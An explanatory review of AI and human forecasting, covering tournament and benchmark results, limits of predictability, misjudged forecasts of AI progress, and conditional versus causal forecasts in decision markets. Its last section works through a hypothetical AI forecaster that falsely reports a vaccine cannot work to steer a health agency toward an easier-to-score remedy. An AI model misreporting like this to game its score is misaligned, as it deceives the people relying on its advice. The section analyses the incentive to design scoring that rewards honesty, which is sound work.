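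These simple systems used to be very competitive. The best of them ranked first in the first quarter of 2025 and second of 96 in the next, but 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Competitors' better scaffolds explain some of this decline, but the underlying models also differed. Metaculus's best entrant used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-scoring outside builders who answered its survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

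The simple systems forecast better with more computation. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average peer score against the other simple systems rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

Estimates differ on how far behind general models are. In May 2026, Metaculus put general models given a simple prompt about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros and projected that the models would pass the Pros around June 2027. Alexander estimated in July that general models were 9 to 12 months behind specialized ones. By November he had reduced his estimate to six months and expected general models to match top humans by the end of the year. Metaculus got its date by extending a straight line through past scores, so the date would be too late if progress has sped up.

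Hobbyists can build competitive specialized systems. They built seven of the top ten systems in the spring tournament, including two of the top three.

### ForecastBench and its old human baseline

ForecastBench consists entirely of yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. One example is whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An example is whether Lionel Messi will score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

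ForecastBench has two main rankings: one for models without tools or news, and a tournament ranking in which developers can use any tools and combinations of models. A system joins the tournament ranking 50 days after its first forecasts, when enough questions have resolved.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems in the tournament ranking were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The top system, from the startup Cassi, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would score at least this far behind them 41% of the time by chance. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14.

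Only Cassi's figure suggests something close to a tie. The other three are above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, but they somewhat favor the superforecasters. A smaller test would have made it even easier for these systems to count as indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median still ranked first overall on July 6, as Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026) noted.

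AI systems had done better on the dataset questions. They matched the superforecasters on these in May, and by July, early results ranked 17 entries above the superforecasters. The institute had expected machines to be strong on these questions, because looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates helps answer them. It was more impressed that Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often require judgment about unusual events. But entrants see a recent market price for each market question, and most would have scored at least as well by copying it.

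The comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters' answers still date from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the difference in questions becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the old baseline also understates what superforecasters can do. According to its *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research from Tetlock's project had found that teams do better than individuals. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they had too many questions and too little time. These objections are reasonable, even though the company has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare.

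A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection, that ForecastBench compares one AI system with the median of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group. Both objections can be right, because the median of people working alone is probably more accurate than most of those people but less accurate than a team that shares its evidence. An AI system that matches this median may therefore be better than a typical superforecaster and still worse than a superforecaster team. Cassi's system combines several models, so it isn't really a single forecaster either.

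The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Alexander wrote that November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, but the ForecastBench evidence he linked to was still the July announcement.

FutureEval compares AI systems with current human forecasts, whereas ForecastBench's superforecaster forecasts date from 2024. But FutureEval's human experts, the Metaculus Pros, are not certified superforecasters, as Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out. Good Judgment considers people for certification only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. Neither benchmark compares today's AI systems with a team of superforecasters working in their usual way. Good Judgment says it has invited the leading AI companies to compete against such a team and that none has accepted.

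Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In a backtest starting in November 2024, an AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90%. This is a useful example of human experts disagreeing with a market and being right. But the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and one correct forecast is weak evidence that 100% confidence was justified.

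### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus (2026). AI forecasters have risen quickly in its rankings. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 cup. No AI had won the cup until that summer, when AI systems took the top two places, according to an October 2026 AFP report.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) lists the standings on August 20, a few weeks before the contest ended. An AI system called laertes was first with 661 points. Two people were second and third with 621 and 588, though a different competitor held second place at the end. The AI systems cassi and manticAI were next.

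A result like this shows that the best AI systems belong among the leaders, but it is much weaker evidence that they are better than the best people. AI systems held five of the top ten places on August 20. If those ten entrants had been equally skilled, AI systems would have had a 22% chance of taking both of the top two places by luck alone. FutureEval reduces the effect of luck by choosing its AI team on separate questions and averaging the team's results.

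Human entrants also put in very different amounts of effort, so a system's relative standing depends on which of them it is compared with. In the spring cup, one of Metaculus's simple AI forecasters came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle of that group.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says these placings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because of how much research they can do. He writes that an AI system can do in half an hour work that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's electoral board for one cup question and followed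 Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans for another.

He also lists remaining faults. AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read. They sometimes misapply probability, give their own reasoning too much weight or miss connections that another forecaster would see. Access to web pages should be fairly easy to fix. The other faults are common among people too, which may be why these systems can still reach the top of an open tournament.

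Whether AI systems or people forecast better may also depend on the subject. Preseen's system beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance. In July, Alexander's best guess was that machines were very slightly better at finance and people very slightly better at everything else. None of these competitions tests long-range questions well. It is also much less certain how well AI systems forecast conditional questions and the future of AI.

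### What trading profits can show

An AI forecaster that is more accurate than a market should be able to make money by trading in it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander described two claims that startup founders made to him at a conference on prediction markets. One founder said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said that his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, designed so that its returns don't depend on whether the whole market rises or falls. Alexander believed them, though he noted that the stock-market result could be luck.

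Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi profit if the founder's account is complete. If market prices were fair, no bet would make money on average, and a trader who started with $35 and added nothing would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ending up with $2 million, whatever their strategy. A higher chance would put their average final wealth above $35, which is impossible with fair bets.

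But a founder's story is much weaker evidence than an audited record. The founder could have left out later deposits or other accounts that lost money. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about it at a conference. Among thousands of traders, a few will be extraordinarily lucky. Even a real profit might come from reacting to news faster than other traders, which doesn't require better judgment about the future.

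The founders' claims could be true even if Dominus is right that no AI system on ForecastBench had clearly beaten an up-to-date market price. ForecastBench scores a system on every question it answers, while a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks most wrong. A system could therefore be slightly less accurate than the market overall and still profit from a few badly priced contracts.

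Public betting tests would be better evidence because anyone can see the losses as well as the wins. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) describes one that covered all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each match, four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet. All the matches took place after the models' training data ended.

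Even so, 104 bets are too few to measure a trading advantage reliably. Suppose a skilled bettor wins 55% of bets at even odds, which is a large advantage. Over 104 bets of $100, that bettor makes $1,040 on average but still loses money about one time in eight. A bettor with no advantage makes a profit 46% of the time.

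## What limits any forecaster, however capable

The best AI forecasters and the best human forecasters may score about the same because both are close to the limit of what anyone could predict, or because they read the same news and overlook the same things. Their scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how low the best possible score is.

### The lowest score anyone can expect

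Some of a forecaster's uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, would disappear with more knowledge. The rest is irreducible, meaning it would remain even if the forecaster had all the obtainable evidence and used it perfectly.

If an event has a 30% chance on the best obtainable evidence, the best forecast is 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Even a superintelligence could not expect a lower score on the same evidence.

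New evidence can lower this floor. Suppose 100 drug trials each have a 30% chance of success on the public evidence, and a new lab test would sort them into 25 with a 90% chance and 75 with a 10% chance. A forecaster would expect a score of 0.21 without the test results and 0.09 with them. The difference of 0.12 came from missing information, and the rest is uncertainty that the test doesn't remove. The floor therefore depends on what information counts as obtainable. Even a coin toss might be partly predictable to someone with a camera that measured the coin's motion just after it left the hand.

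Nobody can observe the floor directly, because each event either happens or doesn't. Disagreement between forecasters is a partial clue to how far above it they are. If the best obtainable probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score (*p* − *q*)² above the floor. When one strong forecaster says 60% and another says 80%, at least one of them is 10 or more percentage points from *q* and could improve its expected score by at least 0.01. Agreement is less informative, because both could lack the same evidence.

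### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In some systems the limit comes from measurement. Two nearly identical states of a chaotic system develop into very different ones, so a tiny error in measuring the present eventually ruins the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the governing laws exactly. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* gives the standard estimate of how far ahead a forecast stays useful:

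$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Here δ is the error in measuring the starting state, and Δ is the largest error the user can accept. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which small errors grow, so after a time *t* an error of δ has become δe^(λt). The prediction horizon, *T*, is the time at which the error reaches Δ.

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Suppose a forecaster knows the temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can accept an error of 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the horizon is 10 days. Measuring the temperature a thousand times more precisely extends the horizon by ln(1000)/λ, which is only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 20.

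According to *Predictability*, this formula is too simple for real systems, partly because errors grow faster from some starting states than from others. Weather centers therefore run many forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting states (Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is relatively predictable.

Under the formula, fine enough measurements could extend the horizon as far as one likes. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that certain flows have a horizon that no reduction in the starting error can extend. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the small ones grow faster. Errors in the position of a storm system double about every three days, while errors in its individual clouds double sooner.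 The small errors then spread to the larger motions.

Palmer illustrates the argument with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes removes some errors, but those that remain are in smaller motions and, in his example, grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only half as much time as the original seven days, the next halving adds half of that, and so on:

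$$7\times\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\dots\right)=14\ \text{days}$$

Lorenz estimated that larger motions in the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead, with limits of about an hour for clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Researchers still argue about how well this describes the real atmosphere. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz used equations for flow in two dimensions. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in simulations of two winter storms, the starting errors were greatest in the largest motions. If that is typical, better measurements of large weather patterns could still improve many forecasts.

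### AI weather models as a test

Weather is a demanding test of machine prediction because experts had already spent decades improving physics-based models. An AI weather model instead learns from about 40 years of records how the atmosphere changes over a short interval, such as six hours, and repeats that step to forecast later days. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past weather alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that doing so would take 10³⁰ years of records.

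That estimate assumed the cruder method of looking for past days that closely resembled today, and proved a very poor guide to what neural networks could do. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading physics-based models, began issuing AI forecasts operationally in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, its AI model has errors 5 to 15% lower than its physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. For precipitation, the AI model gives up to one extra day of warning. It also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model, but tends to underestimate their intensity.

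Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of extreme heat, including record heat, in every region they examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most of the weather variables it covers. Earlier studies found that AI models did worse on record-breaking weather, which seemed natural for systems that learn from the past, but those studies compared forecasts that gave a single value. If there is an 80% chance of 38°C and a 20% chance of 45°C, a model trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 39.4°C, without showing that a record is possible.

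AI models are a poor guide to whether Lorenz's limit exists, because they generally don't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors that would cause it. When researchers make the starting error a thousand times smaller, it grows rapidly at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz described, but generally not in AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent AI models.

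Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They ran four versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps produced useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no rapid early growth of errors. The version with one-hour steps came much closer to showing that growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers think a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions without tracking the errors in them. If so, a model can forecast large weather patterns better by simulating the atmosphere less faithfully.

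Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit more directly. They took 732 starting states from 2020 and adjusted each one until the forecast from the AI model GraphCast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

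These GraphCast runs are not real forecasts, because their starting states were adjusted using the weather that followed. Small changes at the start have large effects later in a chaotic model, so someone who knows the outcome can adjust the starting state to bring the model's result much closer to it. At four days, the adjusted states cut GraphCast's error by 62% but cut the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, so part of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's faults. The experiment makes it more plausible that large weather patterns are predictable beyond two weeks, but nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in advance.

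### Predicting individual lives

There are no known equations for calculating how far ahead social life can be predicted, so the evidence has to come from attempts to predict it. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organizers kept some of the answers secret and used them to score the predictions of 160 teams.

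The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family and 1 is perfect. If 6% of families face eviction, a forecast of 6% for everyone has a Brier score of 0.0564, and an entry scoring 0.05 would lower that only to about 0.0536. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple four-variable benchmark model, which used three facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

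The errors depended much more on which family the teams were predicting than on which method they used. This suggests the data lacked important information, because a better method should have helped with at least some of the families that other teams got wrong. However, all the teams learned from the same few thousand examples, which may have been too few to detect complicated patterns.

Later work supports both explanations. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to learn why their lives had been hard to predict. Some of what mattered had happened after the last survey the teams could use, or the surveys had never measured it. The researchers concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) had far more examples, from Danish national registers. Their model beat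 simpler ones at predicting who would die within four years, but still made many mistakes.

Totals can be predictable even when individual cases aren't. If 1,000 families each have an independent 6% risk of eviction, about 60 will be evicted, and usually between 45 and 75. But a recession could raise the risk for all of them at once, which would make the total much harder to predict.

### Why long-range questions give little feedback

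Forecasters improve by finding out where they were wrong. In ten years, someone who makes weekly forecasts gets about 520 rounds of results, while someone who makes ten-year forecasts gets one. Asking hundreds of ten-year questions at once helps less than it seems, because a single war or pandemic can change many of the answers. Backtests can't easily supply the missing results either, since the training data for a language model trained in 2026 covers the previous ten years.

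Small errors also add up over long periods. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 4%. Over one year, the error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Over ten years, the true chance that the event happens at least once is 18%, but the forecaster's estimate is 34%, and the error adds 0.023 to the expected score. Even a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens, from 0.02 to 0.15, because the outcome is less certain.

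Human forecasts mostly become less accurate the further ahead people predict. In his two-decade study of political experts, Tetlock found that their accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. But the decline depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades, at least for things that change slowly.

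The evidence on AI forecasters covers much shorter periods. In Forecast-Dojo, models with research tools were also less accurate early on and improved as an event unfolded. No language-model forecaster has existed long enough to have a ten-year record.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is especially hard to forecast, even over short periods. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and six were still unsolved.

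AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem on September 8. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Only three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had said that neither humans nor AI had made progress on it.

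The 5% forecast had a Brier score of 0.90, but one miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were unreasonable, especially since people are more likely to write about forecasts that missed. How much the miss should raise an observer's suspicion depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Suppose the observer saw a 25% chance that the forecasters were badly biased and that the true probability was 40%. The miss would raise that 25% to 73%. If the observer had started at 2%, it would rise only to 14%. The Riemann proof isn't a second miss on the same question, but it makes the first harder to dismiss as a fluke.

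A pattern of misses is much stronger evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened, including his own forecasts for a Forecasting Research Institute panel. The table shows some of these forecasts. On the two benchmarks, Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
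|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
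| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None by October 2026 |

Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Problems was about 2054. In his comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

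These forecasts aren't independent, so many of the misses may come from one mistaken assumption about the trend. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, ten in a row would all be too low only about one time in a thousand.

Misses in separate years are better evidence of a lasting bias, and Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some did so even after they knew about the problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says her median forecast in January 2026 was that AI would be able to complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for the best model had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and she thought her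 forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, however, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Some forecasts of AI progress were too slow, but others were about right or too fast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an expert survey from six years before ChatGPT and judged its predictions for 32 milestones about right overall. The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast of very rapid progress, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75%.

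What people are trying to forecast also matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate how long a task AI can complete in real work. He compared forecasts based on benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the forecast task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. So even when forecasters underestimate benchmark scores, people who rely on those scores can overestimate what AI can do in practice.

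The record is reason to expect somewhat faster progress on benchmarks and in mathematics than forecasters predict, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a 5% forecast, for example, raises it only to 13%. A correction based on past misses would also become too large once forecasters had learned from them.

### How much better could forecasters get?

The main reason to think that top human forecasters are near the limit of accuracy is that very different forecasters get similar results. Teams of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters and teams of the best AI systems had almost the same average score in 2026, although they work very differently. The Fragile Families Challenge also showed that changing the method may help very little when evidence is missing. If the remaining errors on world events come mostly from missing evidence, more computing power will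 improve forecasts only slightly.

In spring 2026, the Pros and the AI team had similar average scores but made different forecasts, so at least one team was some way from the best obtainable probability on many questions. Market prices could also be improved, since averaging them with the AIA Forecaster's probabilities gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

Wider research could also help, since no person can read every relevant local newspaper, court filing and data release. Metaculus found that prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average and the others used 1.0, though the link between sources and scores was weaker in a later season. The evidence that more computation helps is stronger, since all eight models in one experiment forecast better at a higher reasoning setting. But the experiment doesn't show how far the improvement would continue above the level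 of the best humans.

Weather forecasting suggests that both sides could be partly right. After decades of expert work, AI still reduced errors by 5 to 15%, but for precipitation this extended the forecast by at most one day. On short-range questions that skilled people have already studied closely, similarly modest gains seem more likely than dramatic ones. There is probably much more to gain on the many questions that nobody has had the time or money to research.

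## Conditional and causal forecasts

Many of those unresearched questions are about choices. A health agency deciding between a cold vaccine and a nasal spray needs to know the chance that colds will halve if it funds the vaccine, if it subsidizes the spray, and if it does nothing. The overall chance that colds will halve is little help in making that decision.

A forecast of *Y* "if" *A* happens can be conditional or causal. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome *Y* given that one observes an event *A*, written P(*Y* | *A*). A causal forecast is the probability of *Y* if someone deliberately brings *A* about, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(*Y* | do(*A*)). The two can differ because an observed event is also evidence about whatever led to it.

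### One election, two answers

Alexander gives the example of a forecaster who was asked in 2025 whether the economy was more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if the Democrats would do the economy no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president might help them win and then continue into 2027.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a slump before an election. The opposition party wins 80% of the time in a slump and 30% of the time otherwise. Whoever wins, next year's economy is bad 70% of the time after a slump and 20% of the time otherwise. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such elections.

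| | Opposition wins | Opposition loses |
|---|---|---|
| Slump | 224 bad economies in 320 (70%) | 56 in 80 (70%) |
| No slump | 36 in 180 (20%) | 84 in 420 (20%) |
| All elections | 260 in 500 (52%) | 140 in 500 (28%) |

P(bad | win) is 52% and P(bad | lose) is 28%, although the winner has no effect on the economy. They differ because a win is evidence of a slump, raising the probability of a slump from 40% to 64%. If someone chose the winner without regard to the slump, that probability would stay at 40%. The causal probability of a bad economy is therefore 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% for either winner.

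The right figure depends on what the user can control. A bank that knows only that the opposition has won should plan for a 52% chance of a bad economy. A donor deciding whether to help the opposition win should use the causal figures, which give no economic reason to prefer either side.

### Adjusting for the common cause

The slump is a confounder, a common cause of the event and the outcome. Within each row of the table, the winner makes no difference, so a forecaster who knows about the slump can remove the error. The two kinds of forecast use the same figures from the rows but weight them differently:

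$$P(Y\mid A)=\sum_z P(Y\mid A,z)\,P(z\mid A)$$

$$P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(A))=\sum_z P(Y\mid A,z)\,P(z)$$

Here *z* stands for the possible states of the common cause, in this case slump or no slump. The conditional forecast weights each state by how common it is among elections the opposition wins, whereas the causal forecast weights it by how common it is among all elections.

This correction is impossible if nobody has measured the common cause. A forecaster who had records only of who won and how the economy did afterwards would see 52% and 28%. Those records would look the same if there were no slumps and the opposition itself damaged the economy, so more records of the same kind would not help.

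Adjusting for a rough measurement can leave most of a false effect in place. Suppose a business survey is right about whether there is a slump 80% of the time, both in slumps and in normal times. Adjusting for the survey's answer instead of the slump itself gives 48% for a win and 31% for a loss, which reduces the false effect only from 24 percentage points to 17.

AI forecasters could adjust for many more variables than people can. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is more than a human team could reasonably work through, but an AI system could do it for more money. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

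Adding variables helps only if they are the right ones. Suppose the winning party cuts public spending, and the cuts damage the economy. A forecaster who holds spending fixed when comparing the parties will remove part of the effect the user wants to know about. The forecaster therefore needs to know which variables cause the event and which result from it, and correlations alone don't show this.

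One could also ask an AI system for the causal probability. The experts Alexander consulted were not enthusiastic about this, but it might work. A language model is trained on text about medical trials and economic mechanisms, so it can use causal knowledge that isn't in a table of past elections. Its answer is hard to check, though, because once the opposition has won, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had lost.

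### Futarchy and decision markets

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) proposed futarchy, a form of government that would rely on forecasts of this kind. Voters would decide what they wanted, and elected representatives would oversee how it was measured. Speculators would then bet on which policies would achieve it, and the government would adopt a policy if market prices indicated that it would increase national welfare.

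The bets would take place in decision markets, which have a separate market for each option. One market covers the case where the opposition wins. Its contract pays $1 if the economy then turns out badly and nothing if it doesn't, and traders get their money back if the opposition loses. They therefore care only about what happens when the opposition wins, and with the numbers above they should pay 52 cents. In the market for the case where the opposition loses, they should pay 28 cents. Even traders who know these probabilities exactly have no reason to move the prices to the causal figure of 40 cents unless they learn something about the slump.

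Critics have made this objection repeatedly for at least a decade. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* imagines a market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In this example, whether Kim Jong-un was still in power in North Korea affected both her chances of winning and the risk of an attack. The market would have estimated the risk under Clinton at one in three. That would be the correct conditional probability, but it wouldn't show whether electing her would make an attack more likely. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues more generally that a conditional probability is the chance of an outcome when we observe an event, and that the chance may be different when we cause the event ourselves.

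Hanson accepts that the problem exists. In *Decision Selection Bias* he discusses a market that estimates a company's share price conditional on whether the company keeps or dismisses its chief executive. If the board knows more than the traders, its decision reveals information about the company. For example, the board may keep the executive because it has seen good sales figures. The price conditional on keeping the executive will then be high partly because of those figures.

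But Hanson disputes how serious the flaw is in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight. The bias disappears if the traders know everything the decision-maker knows, because they then learn nothing new from the decision. If the traders in the election market could see that there was a slump, both contracts would cost 70 cents. Letting insiders trade and announcing the time of the decision in advance would reduce the bias. How much it would help depends on how much information decision-makers keep to themselves, and boards and cabinets often have a lot that is confidential.

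Hanson also points out that random decisions solve the problem. Suppose a government opens markets on 1,000 small policies and announces that it will pick ten at random and decide each by coin toss. Traders get their money back on the other 990. A coin toss has no common cause with the economy, so the prices should reflect causal forecasts, and the government can use them to decide the 990 policies. The method requires the government to make ten arbitrary decisions and traders to tie up money in bets that will probably be cancelled.

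### Why a forecaster might misreport an option

Decision markets would have another problem even without confounding. A forecaster can influence which option people choose, and only the forecasts for that option are scored. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that forecasters can therefore profit by lying.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the higher chance of profit according to a prediction market. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees with the forecast for wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3.

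If the trader tells the truth, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the forecast for wind was already right. The trader does better by correcting the solar forecast to 1/3 and falsely claiming that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction. Since the company never invests in wind, the wind market is void and the trader loses no points for the lie. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such manipulation as carrying no penalty after the fact.

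The same incentive could affect an AI forecaster that advises on actions. Suppose a health agency asks it for the probability that each of two cold remedies will work, funds the one with the higher probability, and scores only the forecast for that remedy. The forecaster believes that a vaccine has a 60% chance of working and a nasal spray has a 10% chance. If it reports this honestly, the agency funds the vaccine, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that the vaccine cannot work, the agency funds the spray, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The forecaster thus gains by steering the agency to the worse remedy, whose outcome is easier to predict.

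The Brier score fails to reward honesty here because the forecast affects what gets scored. Chen and colleagues proved that honest forecasts can be guaranteed to earn the best expected score in a decision market only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen. The score must also compensate for how small that chance was. The simplest method is to divide the ordinary score, *S*, by the probability *r* of choosing the option. The expected total is then

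$$\sum_a r_a\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[S(p_a)]}{r_a}=\sum_a \mathbb{E}[S(p_a)]$$

where *p* is the forecast for each option *a*. The probabilities of choosing the options cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Its expected score is the same as if people tried every option and scored all the forecasts.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for the whole exam if any question might be marked, and if a question that is less likely to be marked counts for more.

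The next table applies this to the health agency. In the second and third rows, the agency 5% of the time funds the remedy that looks worse. Lower scores are better.

| Agency's method | Honest forecaster | Forecaster who claims the vaccine cannot work |
|---|---|---|
| Always fund the likelier remedy | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Sometimes fund the other, ordinary score | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sometimes fund the other, score divided by its chance | 0.33 | 0.69 |

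An occasional random choice therefore isn't enough by itself. Honesty gives the better score only after the division.

With honest forecasts, this solution's random choices lower the agency's chance of funding an effective remedy from 60% to 57.5%. The agency could make random choices rarer, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that the rewards then vary enormously and the worst losses become very large. Even when the spray has a 5% chance of being funded, an honest forecaster who reasonably gave it a 10% chance of working gets a penalty of 0.81/0.05 = 16.2 if the agency funds it and it works. Rewards that vary this much would be a very noisy signal for training an AI system.

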